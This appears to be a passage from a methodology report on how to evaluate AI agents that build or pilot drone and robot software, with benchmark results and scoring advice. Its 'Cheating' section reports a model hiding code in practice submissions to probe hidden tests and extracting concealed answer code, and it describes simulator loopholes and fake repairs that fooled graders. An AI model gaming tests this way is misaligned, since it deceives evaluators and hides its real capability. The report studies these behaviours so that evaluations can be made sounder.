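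Builders also choose when to stop. Burke abandoned the project after the first stage and resumed it only when Google released a model with a bigger context window. A report written before then would have described a failure. A proper test fixes the task, the time limit and the number of attempts in advance. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) comes closer to this. It gives coding agents predefined tasks for a flying robot that handles objects, compares different kinds of feedback, and adds physical experiments to the simulated ones.

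A few good flights are also weak evidence of reliability. *vibe debugging hardware* mentions faults that appear on one flight in fifty. Ten test flights would miss such a fault 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82), and a builder would need 149 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Case reports are much better at showing what a test should include. Before DeCamp's first attempt, few benchmark designers would have thought to test whether an agent checks the kill switch. An evaluator could now give an agent a drone with a broken kill switch, two swapped propellers and a slow radio, and see which of these faults the agent notices before take-off.

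## Tests in which the model flies the drone itself

In most of the tests and projects so far, the AI finished its work before the drone took off. In many drone benchmarks for language models, the model instead controls the drone throughout the flight, steering by one camera image after another, and writes no flight software.

Suppose a model is piloting the quadcopter through the office building and a cleaning trolley blocks the corridor. The model has to recognise the trolley (perception), decide whether to wait or go round it (judgment), and respond before the picture is out of date (speed). An agent that writes the software in advance has to foresee that something might block the corridor and write code to handle it, without ever seeing the trolley. But it can spend an hour on that code, test it and fix it. The agent's own speed doesn't matter once the program is running, because the program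 can check for obstacles many times a second.

Models scored low in early piloting tests. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could search a simulated city or forest from a drone with a downward-facing camera. The best model found 42% of the targets in the easier searches. In the harder ones, the best result was 6.5%, while untrained people found 60.8%.

### DroneCATS and knowing when to stop

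In September 2026, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* introduced DroneCATS, a simulated benchmark for nine models. At each step, the model receives one camera image, the instruction and its own last five actions. It then picks one of four actions:

- **Go:** choose a point in the image and estimate how far away it is.
- **Rotate:** turn on the spot to look around.
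- **Think:** hover and reason for longer about the next step.
- **Finished:** declare that the drone has arrived.

A fixed program turns the chosen point into a velocity, and an ordinary flight controller flies the drone at that velocity. The model succeeds if, within 300 seconds, it declares arrival while the drone is within 5 metres of the target and has the target in view.

Each model made 20 flights in each of four tasks. In "approach", the target stands still and is visible from the start. In "search", the drone starts facing away from the target. The other two tasks repeat these with a moving target. The table shows seven of the nine models.

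| Model | Came within 5 m (approach) | Approach | Search | Track | Search and track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 65% | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 25% | 5% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 35% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

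Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, got close to the target in 18 of 20 approaches, more often than any other model. It succeeded in only seven, and in the rest it declared arrival too early or not at all. On average, it declared arrival with 63% of the distance still to go, or about 10 metres on a 16-metre approach. The even smaller Qwen3.5-2B tended to declare arrival when the drone was farther from the target than at the start, and Cosmos3-Edge-2B never declared it.

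These failures are more surprising because a model could raise its score by declaring arrival after every move. A false declaration doesn't end the flight, and one correct declaration is enough to succeed. Older systems avoided these failures by ending the flight automatically at a set distance from the target. Under that rule, Qwen3.5-9B would have won the approach task by 20 percentage points.

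A written program can make this decision by comparing a distance with a limit. The agent has to write the comparison correctly and the program needs a decent estimate of the distance, but the agent can test both before the flight, whereas the pilot model has to keep applying the rule at every step.

DroneCATS also measures speed, because its clock keeps running while the model works out an answer. In a harder version, each model commanded four drones at once and had to find a particular car or sign among four lookalikes. GPT-5 issued a round of commands about every 19 seconds, or about 16 per flight, while the Gemini models issued one about every 7 seconds, or about 45 per flight. GPT-5 succeeded in 20% of these flights and ran out of time in the rest, while Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 80%. The smaller models had a different problem. When Qwen3.5-9B sent all four drones forward, it gave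 them the same image coordinates 70% of the time, even though each drone had a different view.

The targets in the tracking tests moved at 0.3 metres a second at most, about a fifth of walking pace, so the high scores don't mean that these models could follow a pedestrian. The drone could cover only 3 metres in each 2.5-second step, or 1.2 metres a second, so a person walking normally would have outpaced it even with a perfect model in control.

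Small differences in the table mean little, since a single flight changes a score by 5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the whole set of flights with Gemini 3.7 Flash, its score on a single task typically varied by about 10 points. The results also predate the latest models, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the nine models tested.

### MissionBench

Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) set more varied missions in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*. Their benchmark, MissionBench, has 120 missions in five simulated environments. A model might have to read a car's license plate, inspect a burning ship, drop a package next to a tent or follow a road. On each move, the model chooses a direction and a distance. It has 20 moves for most missions and 50 for patrols.

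The researchers tested 22 models on 30 of the missions and published the results in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest completion rate, at 34.8%. Gemini Robotics 1.6 reached 32.2%, and the much smaller Gemma-4-31B reached 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 3.3% and GPT-5.4 completed 2.0%. All of these models are now old, so the scores reflect early 2026 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

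People succeeded in 70% of the missions when they had to use the same images and commands as the models, and in 84.4% when they flew with a keyboard. Only two people took the first test and three took the second, but the gap between people and models is too large to be explained by the choice of volunteers. The awkward controls explain some of the models' difficulty, but most of it has other causes.

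Errors in locating the target also explain only part of the models' poor performance. Navaratnarajah and colleagues separately tested how accurately models could mark the target in a single image. This skill had a correlation of 0.46 with progress in the missions, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variance between models (0.46² = 0.21). Opus 4.6 was the best of all the models at estimating the target's distance, but it couldn't turn those estimates into a sensible series of moves. In the missions, it used 83% of its moves and got only 19% closer to the target on average.

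MissionBench limits how many moves a model can make but not how long it can take. A model that takes a minute over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately, so the results are evidence about perception and judgment but not about speed.

### The delay on a real drone

Gorpynich measured the delay directly in December 2026, with Claude piloting a Ryze Tello, a small consumer drone. Claude had to find a particular picture on the wall of a room and move until it was in the centre of the camera's view. One step took about nine seconds:

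| Part of the step | Time |
|---|---|
| Get a picture from the drone | 0.5 s |
| Estimate distances in the picture | 0.1 s |
| Claude chooses a move | 5.6 s |
| The drone carries it out | 2–3 s |

The drone starts to move 6.2 seconds after the camera captures the image Claude is acting on. The Tello's camera produces 30 images a second, so about 186 more arrive in that time, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers almost 9 metres. The task was possible only because a picture on a wall doesn't move. Andon Labs had its agents write code because step-by-step commands were too slow to follow a person.

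A faster model would shorten each step, but even if Claude answered ten times faster, a step would still take between three and four seconds, most of it spent moving. To go faster than that, Claude would have to start choosing the next move before the drone had finished the last one, as a conventional program does.

Two other programs contributed to the flights. One blocked any move that would end within 35 centimetres of an obstacle it had detected, so Claude was not solely responsible for avoiding the furniture. The other checked whether Claude had finished by comparing the camera's view with the reference picture, whereas DroneCATS lets the model decide when it has finished. Gorpynich published videos of the flights but no success rate or model version, so the trial provides good evidence about delay but very little about reliability.

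### Practice first, then new scenes

Artificial Analysis published a simulated humanoid test in November 2026 in which models both wrote code and controlled the robot. The models practised first, then took only their notes and code into new scenes.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. All the models could walk the robot to its goal. They did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher's rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

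The design is mixed because the model is still present during the scored episodes. It may have written a good routine during practice and then run it, or it may have steered the robot through a new scene by looking at the pictures. The 61% figure doesn't distinguish between these, but two extra sets of runs would, one with the saved code but no model and one with the model but none of its saved files. If the code did nearly as well alone, the result would be evidence of development ability, and the same software could run on a robot with no connection to Astra.

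### Will general models control robots directly?

Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model built by OpenAI, briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of several specialised models. This cast doubt on the assumption, held by most roboticists until the autumn of 2026, that a robot needed either conventional software or a model trained specially on robot data.

Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that it is "totally possible" for one large model to do both the reasoning and the movement well, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton, whom Williams also interviewed, doesn't expect Astra to take over. Shen argues that it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

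The evidence for Zhang's side has grown since then. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports a test in which a two-armed robot had to select objects. Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it processed the camera images and controlled the arms itself, while conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. The comparison depends on how good that software was, and Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells services to AI developers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every specialised system.

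Astra struggles with fine and fast movements. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. When it tried to control a walking robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Precision may already be improving. Playground found that the best system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the three months to November.

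A model's slowness and size are harder to work around on a drone than on a robot arm. An arm can pause over a puzzle piece indefinitely, at a cost of about $5 per attempt in Toropov's test, but a hovering drone drains its battery while it waits. A Tello flies for about 13 minutes, enough for fewer than 90 decisions at nine seconds each. If the office quadcopter loses its Wi-Fi signal in the far room, a model in a data centre can't control it.

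The DroneCATS results are discouraging for the obvious solution of running a smaller model on the drone itself. Cosmos3-Edge-2B, which NVIDIA designed for this sort of use, issued about two commands a second even on a powerful data-centre chip, and it never completed a flight successfully. Models that fit on a drone will improve, but in 2026 those small enough were also the ones that lost track of the rules.

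The most likely outcome for drones therefore seems to be that a large model chooses the goal every few seconds and fast conventional software handles everything in between. According to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), most participants at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to share the work in a similar way. DroneCATS and MissionBench already work like this, since their models never control the motors directly. Williams adds that models like Astra are useful for developing robots whether or not the models end up steering them.

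### When piloting and development scores disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 3.3% of MissionBench's missions, but the small model it trained for Holder steered without error by following arrows in a picture. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, but the results show that a model that flies a drone poorly can train another model to steer well.

A model that scores poorly as a pilot can still be a strong developer if the finished software doesn't inherit the weakness that lowered its score. Slow responses are the clearest example. A model that forgets to declare its arrival may also write a good stopping rule, and a model that is mediocre at interpreting images can install an object detector that is more accurate than it is.

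Conversely, a model can fly well without being able to write the difficult software if the test supplies it. DroneCATS provides the flight controller and the code that turns a point in the image into a movement, so a quick model with good judgment can do well. Similarly, MissionBench's volunteers could fly most missions with a keyboard, which takes no knowledge of Kalman filters. Gemma-4-31B, which completed eight times as many missions as Opus 4.6, may well be a similar case, though these missions don't test whether it can write an estimator.

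Some piloting failures count against a model as a developer. If it regularly mistakes a wall for a doorway in the camera image, it may also miss the same mistake in a map made by its own software, unless it finds another way to check the map. An evaluator who has only a piloting score should check the failed flights for such errors before guessing how well the model would write the software.

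## How to score an agent that builds drone software

Writing, integrating and debugging drone software are separate jobs, and an agent's score on one is weak evidence about the others. An agent can write a good route planner and then fail to connect it to the camera, or connect everything correctly and miss a bug that only matters when the battery runs low. The table shows which of these jobs each existing test scores separately, and whether any of the software flew on a real drone.

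| Test | Writing | Integrating | Debugging | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneBench (four control tasks) | Yes | No | No | No |
| ControlHarbor (other simulated machines) | Yes | No | No | No |
| AeroGen (mission scripts) | Yes, short scripts | No | No | Three flights |
| Drone-Bench (find and follow a person) | Yes, five sub-tasks | No | No | Demonstrations only |
| Project Fetch, 2026 | Yes | Partly, by connecting sensors | No | No, a walking robot |
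| Simulated humanoid | Only through the robot's results | No | No | No |
| DroneCATS and MissionBench | No, the model is the pilot | No | No | No |

In most of these tests, agents debug their own code until it works, but nobody scores the debugging separately. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent could fix someone else's half-working quadcopter.

*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, compares testing components separately or as a whole system to unit and integration testing in ordinary software. A test of the whole system is closer to real use, but a failure doesn't show for certain which component was faulty. The paper recommends testing components both alone and together.

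### Joining parts that already work

To score integration alone, an evaluator can supply working parts and ask the agent to join them. For the office quadcopter, these would be a position estimator, a map, a planner, a person detector and an autopilot. Before the test, the evaluator joins the parts with their own code and checks that the drone completes its missions. If the agent's version fails, the fault is almost certainly in the agent's joining code. The parts should have realistic mismatches, such as conflicting height conventions and late camera images.

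The closest robotics benchmark is *ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2026), which has 108 tasks in which a model moves code from ROS 1 to ROS 2. Many of the faults appear only once the programs are running and exchanging messages. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey, gives results for six models. In 56.5% of attempts, the code built without errors but failed the tests, and in another 26.1% it didn't build. Checking only that the code compiled would have missed most of the failures.

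The best model passed 10.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. With up to three rounds of repair, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49.1%. A real agent can run its code and read the errors, so the first-attempt score would badly understate its ability.

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) scored integration and debugging separately in ordinary software, with 100 tasks for each. For debugging, the model had to find the cause of a failure from 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal log messages. The best scores were 50.7% for integration and 31.7% for debugging. These models are all old now, but their differences are still informative. Grok 4 scored 36.3% on integration and 5.7% on debugging, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 11.7% and 20.0%, so neither score predicts the other very well.

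### Repairing planted faults

To score debugging, the evaluator can plant faults in a complete working system. The evaluator then has a list of everything that's wrong.

Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, scored AI repairs to navigation software for a simulated wheeled robot. Each task had one or two faults, and Dan checked every repair with 21 simulated missions that the agent never saw and some other tests. Claude Opus 5.5's repairs passed every check on 98 of 100 tasks. On the 50 two-fault tasks in Dan's main analysis, 49 repairs passed but only 17 removed both faults.

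In one task, the robot steered back toward its route ten times too weakly and lacked a rule to slow down in turns. Of the 21 missions, six failed with the weak steering alone, none with the missing rule alone, and 16 with both faults. After Opus corrected the steering, the robot completed every mission even though the rule was still missing. A missing low-battery landing rule on a quadcopter would be the same sort of fault, because every short test flight would go well without the rule.

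Leaving a fault in place can be reasonable. Of the 32 faults that remained, 18 were constants whose correct values the documentation didn't state, and Dan's instructions called for minimal fixes. Without that instruction, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 passing repairs. A fair score sheet would show both whether the robot works and how many of the documented faults the agent removed.

Dan also tested diagnosis by hiding the code and asking the agent to pick the cause from a list of possible faults. Opus named both faults in only 10 of the 50 tasks that had two, though the instructions didn't say there could be two. When it could use a simulator to see what each suspected fault would look like, it was right every time. Any debugging score therefore has to be reported with whether the agent had access to a simulator.

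Real faults might be harder to fix than planted ones. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) contains 33 real defects in Nav2, ROS 2's navigation software, and three leading models repaired 24% to 36% of them. But they had to submit each patch without running it, while Dan's agents could run tests and a simulator. Dan also tried 97 real bug fixes from ArduPilot and two ROS packages, and Opus 5.5 passed 88 of them with tools. The model may have seen some of these public fixes in training, and ordinary software tests graded the results. Even so, the tools probably explain much of the gap between Opus 5.5's score and those on *RoboBugBench*.

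Tuzikov also requires each repair to fix the defect and preserve behaviour that worked before, a precaution that any drone test should copy. Without it, a patch could meet the requirement "no collision" by making a robot stay still or a quadcopter hover in place. A patch that fixes the defect but breaks behaviour that worked before is labelled "fixed but regressed".

### Stage scores don't multiply neatly

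Suppose the office mission has five stages and the agent's software gets through each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the software completes the whole mission in about 59% of flights (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and fails about two in five, despite scoring well on every stage.

The failures may not be independent, so five stages that each succeed on 90% of flights can give a mission success rate anywhere from 50% to 90%. The rate is 90% if all the stages fail on the same flights, perhaps the ones in a dark corridor, and 50% if each stage fails on a different tenth of the flights.

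Bad output from one stage can also cause failures in the next. Suppose the agent's map is good in 60% of runs, and its navigation program works 90% of the time with a good map but 10% with a bad one. Navigation then scores 90% when tested separately with the evaluator's map, but works in only 58% of full missions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). This happened with Fable 5, whose navigation had passed in simulation but failed when an earlier stage mistook a wall for a doorway.

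Combining stages can also change how the agent works. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) tested agents on 489 software tasks, both in separate stages and from start to finish. When working from start to finish, most models got better at setting up the programming environment, because later errors exposed mistakes that they went back and fixed. They got worse at writing tests, often producing trivial ones that their own code would pass. No formula can convert stage scores into a mission score, so an evaluator has to measure both.

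It also helps to record where each failed mission went wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Embodied First Exam* for coding agents controlling 47 kinds of simulated robot. They labelled the earliest mistake that an agent didn't correct, or an irreversible event such as a fall. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same task, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. Switching models may therefore not get a drone past the hardest stage of a mission.

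### The best attempt and the average attempt

If an agent passes each of five tasks 20% of the time, its chance of passing a given task at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Its chance of passing every task at least once, with ten tries at each, is 0.893⁵, or about 57%. But its chance of passing all five in a single run is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

An agent that "passed every task at least once" could therefore still almost never produce a complete set of working programs. GPT-6 Astra has this kind of result on Drone-Bench, although its demonstration flight suggests it is much better than the agent in this example. Anthropic and Andon Labs were right to publish averages next to the best results for the earlier models.

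Extra tries often help less than the formula predicts. In Kottamasu and colleagues' debugging tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31.7% on an average try and 39.0% at least once in three tries. If it had the same independent 31.7% chance on every task, three tries would have raised its score to 68%. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and many almost never. On the tasks it almost never solved, a tenth try probably helps little more than a third try.

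A best-of-ten result is also of little use to a warehouse owner who has no simulator for picking the best program. One remedy is to have the agent choose one of its ten programs before the evaluator scores any. The chosen program's score is close to what that owner would get.

Averages are reliable only when they come from enough runs. Opus 4.7 completed five robot-dog tasks in all three of its trials, and Anthropic called it "quite reliable" at them. If the true failure rate were 63%, three successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time (0.37³ = 0.05), so three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

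Li and colleagues note that a repetition in an evaluation can mean a new program, another run of the same program or a changed scene. Twenty flights with one program measure only that program, so an evaluator who wants to measure the agent has to have it write a program from scratch 20 times.

### Partial credit and the baseline

Even when every agent fails the full mission, partial credit can separate one that nearly succeeds from one that never takes off. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-Bench*, use this formula in some of their robot tasks:

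score = (m − b) ÷ (n − b)

Here n is the number of conditions for success, b is how many were already true at the start, and m is the most that were true at once. If a mission has ten conditions, of which three are true before take-off and at most eight are true at once, the score is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. Subtracting b stops an agent from earning credit for a drone that is undamaged because it never left the ground. Ma and colleagues report the number of complete successes separately.

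An evaluation needs to report both the average score and the number of complete successes. In the simulated humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 points out of 100 and succeeded completely in 61 of 100 episodes. Artificial Analysis calls the 71.0 the test's score, and a careless reader could mistake it for a success rate. The two numbers differ because the 39 failed episodes earned about a quarter of full marks on average.

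Partial credit can change which model ranks higher. Li and colleagues cite an older test of household tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro completed more of the steps than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.4% against 65.3%) but fewer of the tasks (62.3% against 64.0%). Drone tests should also make an exception to partial credit for crashes. A quadcopter that visits four of five rooms and then flies into someone should not score 80%.

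The baseline determines what a score of 100% means. A human-AI baseline like Drone-Bench's goes out of date as coding agents improve. Evaluators can deal with this by keeping the original programs as a fixed reference and publishing raw measurements, such as metres of error. They should also compare results that were selected in the same way. A team that reworks its program until it flies well has in effect picked its best attempt, which gives it an advantage over the average of ten untouched agent runs.

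Very simple baselines are also useful. Wang and colleagues check that every task fails when the robot does nothing. Where they have a reference solution, they check that the task passes with it, which proves that the task is possible. Dan wrote a program that undid any planted fault it recognised from the list of possible edits, and it repaired 84% of the tasks in the main analysis without understanding the code. An agent that had seen that list in training could get a high score in the same way.

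### Hidden tests, submission limits and new places

An agent that sees the result of each submission can learn about the test as well as about the drone. It can also pass by luck. If a weak program passes 10% of the time because the simulated scenes vary, an agent that submits it 15 times has a 79% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Holder allowed 15 to 30 submissions per task and hid the scoring code, which limits these problems but doesn't remove them. With a low limit, though, an agent may waste its few submissions on a misunderstanding about the file format. It seems better to allow a generous number of practice submissions and then score the final program once on scenes that weren't used in practice.

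Ma and colleagues measured how much such new conditions affect scores. Their agents trained control models for robot arms and could ask for practice scores as they worked. In 29 of 36 sessions, the agent's final version beat the first one it had tested. When the final test used the same tasks, practice scores predicted the final scores to within 5 points. When the test added disturbances the agents had never seen, scores fell by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 on the other. Several agents had practised on disturbances they had invented, but none closed the gap.

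Wang and colleagues include a version of this for drones. The agent tunes a flight controller in one simulator and deploys it to a second whose physics differ in undisclosed ways. The second simulator includes models of wind and of the air cushion near the ground, fitted to data from real flights. The agent gets some feedback from it, but the final score comes from new flights. This is probably the best available rehearsal for moving software from a simulator to a real drone.

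A test's description should also state what the agent can observe and what it can undo. Wang and colleagues ran 391 tasks under two conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% when it had the simulator's exact data and unlimited restarts, but only 30% when it had just the robot's sensors and usually no restarts. In follow-up runs, adding restarts to the harder version helped more than adding exact data. A real quadcopter can't return to the moment before a crash, so a score that depends on restarts is weak evidence of how well an agent can learn on real hardware.

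Another option is to hide the verdict from the agent and ask it whether it succeeded, as Li and colleagues do in their benchmark, CodeActionBench. The strongest agent tested judged its own result correctly in 68 of 75 attempts, including some that failed. This ability matters for a drone developer, who has to decide when a program is ready to fly.

### Cheating

In June 2026, METR published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its practice submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

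METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The treatment of cheating changed the estimate enormously:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

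Counting cheating as failure probably makes the model look too weak, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success rewards the wrong ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting scores a robust measurement. The least bad policy is to count cheating as failure in the main score, publish the other results beside it, then close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

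A simulator has many loopholes. It stores the drone's true position, so a program could read that instead of estimating it from sensors. It may also store the floor plan, or the location of the person the drone is supposed to find. Other loopholes are in the physics. If a simulator treats the drone as a point and checks for collisions 50 times a second, a drone flying at 10 metres a second moves 20 centimetres between checks and can pass through a 10-centimetre wall. An agent could exploit this by accident, because an automatic search for the fastest route will find routes through walls.

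Scoring rules can accept faulty software. In two cases, Dan's checks accepted a robot that kept turning on the spot at its goal, because they measured only its forward speed. Tuzikov wrote 11 fake repairs that hid a fault without fixing it, and the benchmark's scoring rule accepted all of them. In one fake, the program reported that it had accepted a new setting and then ignored it. A stricter statistical comparison with correctly repaired robots caught four of the fakes and accepted all five genuine fixes. Some of the other fakes made no difference to the recorded data, so a reviewer would have to read the code or record more data to catch them.

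Wang and colleagues take three precautions that would suit a drone test. They keep the scoring program on a separate system that the agent can't reach. When an agent has full access to the simulator, they usually replay only its list of robot commands in a fresh copy, so the agent gains nothing by editing the simulator's memory to move an object. Before they add a new set of tasks, they also tell an agent to pass the tasks without solving them. If it passes even one, they fix the scoring before adding the set.

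### Refusals and weak harnesses

Some errors make a score too low. A model may refuse to write software that follows a person, or a safety filter may end the session halfway. Suppose an agent refuses eight of 20 runs and succeeds in nine of the other 12. Its success rate is 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. The lower figure describes what an ordinary user would get, but the higher one is closer to what the model can do, which matters if somebody finds a way around the refusals.

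OpenAI gave METR both the normal version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safety restrictions. Evaluators without such access can choose a harmless task that needs the same engineering, such as following a coloured box on wheels. But some refusals are correct. One set of tasks in Wang and colleagues' exam mixes hazardous requests with similar harmless ones, and the agent has to refuse the hazardous requests and complete the harmless ones.

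The harness can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 22% in Claude Code. Gemini 4 Argon did worse in Google's own harness (24%) than in Codex (29%), perhaps partly because Google's harness ends the session whenever a content filter blocks a reply. An evaluator who used only Claude Code could have underestimated Astra by about a third. Testing an agent in two or three harnesses and reporting each result is an easy way to check for this. Tuzikov also handles technical breakdowns sensibly, leaving them out of the success rate but always reporting their number next to it.

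### Time, money and human help

An agent with a larger budget can try more ideas. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of a GPT-6 Astra attempt at $27, about four times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5. Astra solved 34% of the tasks and Opus 25%, so each success cost roughly $80 for Astra and $27 for Opus. But Astra also solved about 86 tasks that Opus failed. Failed attempts typically cost more than successful ones, so an evaluator who counts only the cost of successes will make an agent look cheaper than it is.

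Human help is harder to measure. Li and colleagues point out that researchers often report it as one number, although resetting a robot, labelling data, correcting mistakes and watching for danger are different kinds of work. An agent that no longer needs corrections may still need someone to put the drone back on its pad. For each intervention, a log should record the time, what the person did and whether the agent learned anything from it.

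| Intervention | Example | How to count the run |
|---|---|---|
| Routine handling | Swapping an empty battery | As normal |
| Approval | Allowing the agent to install a program | As normal, if the person approves everything |
| Safety stop | Taking over just before a collision | As a failure |
| Information | Mentioning that the camera is upside down | As assisted |
| Repair | Correcting a line of code | As assisted |

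An assisted success doesn't count toward agent-alone performance, but evaluators should still report it. If one hint turns failure into success, the agent may need only one small improvement to work alone.

### A score sheet for inspecting warehouse shelves

Suppose a drone has to fly through a warehouse, find which of 40 shelves are empty, and land where it started. A mission succeeds if the drone reports at least 38 shelves correctly, touches nothing and lands within ten minutes. The agent writes 20 programs, starting from scratch each time. The evaluator flies each program once, in a simulated warehouse with a layout the agent has never seen. All the results below are invented.

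| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Stages tested alone, with working inputs | Map 17 of 20; position 18; route 19; spotting empty shelves 16; landing 19 |
| **Complete missions, without help** | **6 of 20 (95% confidence interval 12% to 54%)** |
| Assisted successes | 1, after a person said that the camera was upside down |
| Cheating | 1 program read the shelf contents from the simulator's files |
| First stage to fail in the other 12 missions | Map 6; position 2; route 1; spotting 3; landing 0 |
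| Average run | 27 of 40 shelves correct |
| Best run | 40 of 40 shelves correct, landed after six minutes |
| Other interventions | 9 approvals, no safety stops |
| Refusals and breakdowns | No refusals; 1 harness crash, rerun |
| Time and cost | 3 hours and $30 per run; $100 per unaided success |
| Baseline | Two engineers with the same coding agent: 17 of 20 missions |
| Real flights | 3 of 6 |

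A company could truthfully advertise the best run, which was perfect, but the agent succeeded in only six of 20 missions. Multiplying the five stage scores gives an expected success rate of 55%, or 11 missions. Twenty runs are too few to be sure, but the most likely explanation for the gap is a problem between the stages. Half of the 12 ordinary failures began with the map, although 17 of 20 maps had passed when tested alone. Those maps may have been accurate enough for the stage test but not for a drone that had to fly between the shelves. If so, the evaluator should make the map test stricter.

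The two disputed runs matter less here than they did for METR. Counting both as successes would raise the score from 30% to 40%, which is well inside the confidence interval.

In the real warehouse, the evaluator tested only the six programs that had succeeded in simulation, which is sensible because a crash could bring down a shelf. Three of the six worked, so the agent's real-world success rate is closer to three in 20 than to three in six, unless some of the programs that failed in simulation would have flown well in the warehouse.

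## What an agent's score says about help to human builders

The warehouse score sheet measures A, the success rate of an agent working alone. A reader may want to know how much the same agent would help a person build a drone. This is uplift, the difference between people's success rates with AI (T) and without it (H). A high A guarantees some uplift for people who would otherwise fail, provided they can use the agent, but a low A doesn't show whether the agent would help people.

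### Handing over the whole job

A person who has an agent can give it the entire task. Let r be the probability that this works, meaning that the person hands over the job and, if the agent writes good software, ends up with a drone that completes the mission. People with AI then succeed at least r × A of the time, so

T − H ≥ r × A − H

Suppose an agent gets the quadcopter across the office building in 60% of runs (A = 0.6), handing over works for 80% of amateurs (r = 0.8), and 10% of amateurs would succeed without AI (H = 0.1). Then T is at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and uplift is at least 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.38, or 38 percentage points.

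The true figure could be much higher, because the bound counts only what people can achieve by delegating the job to the agent. An amateur who never delegates the job might still finish it with a few hints from the model. Holder makes the same argument informally. Agents still failed often on some DroneBench tasks, and a novice would struggle to debug those failures, but an agent that completes a good share of tasks by itself can clearly help a non-expert.

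The bound is useful only when r × A is larger than H. For engineers with H = 0.9, the same agent gives 0.48 − 0.9 = −0.42. A negative bound provides no information about these engineers, so it doesn't mean that AI would make them worse.

A also has to match the conditions the person will work in, so it should be the average result with a similar budget and harness, not the best of ten runs. The invented warehouse agent succeeded in 30% of simulated missions but only about 15% of real ones. With r = 0.8, this means real-world T is at least about 12%.

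### What r hides

Handing over works only if five things go right. If each went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, r would be 0.77 (0.95⁵).

The person needs access to the agent, and the best models may be unreleased, too expensive or blocked in their country. The model may also refuse to help. It will rarely refuse a farmer who wants to inspect a fence, but it might refuse a stalker, so r can differ between two users of the same agent. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures in A shouldn't count them again in r.

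Somebody has to assemble the hardware, but tests of agents usually start with a working machine. Two of DeCamp's propellers flew off, and no flight software could have repaired that fault. Buying a finished consumer drone avoids most of these hardware problems.

The person must also recognise a bad result. Rejecting a good program lowers r, and so does breaking one while trying to fix it. Keeping a broken program doesn't lower r, because A already counts that run as a failure. Someone who reliably spots broken programs can exceed the bound by running the agent again. With A = 0.6, at least one of two independent runs succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4² = 0.84).

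Last, people have to choose to delegate work to the agent. An amateur who distrusts it, or who enjoys programming, may do the hardest part themselves.

### Why a low score is not reassuring

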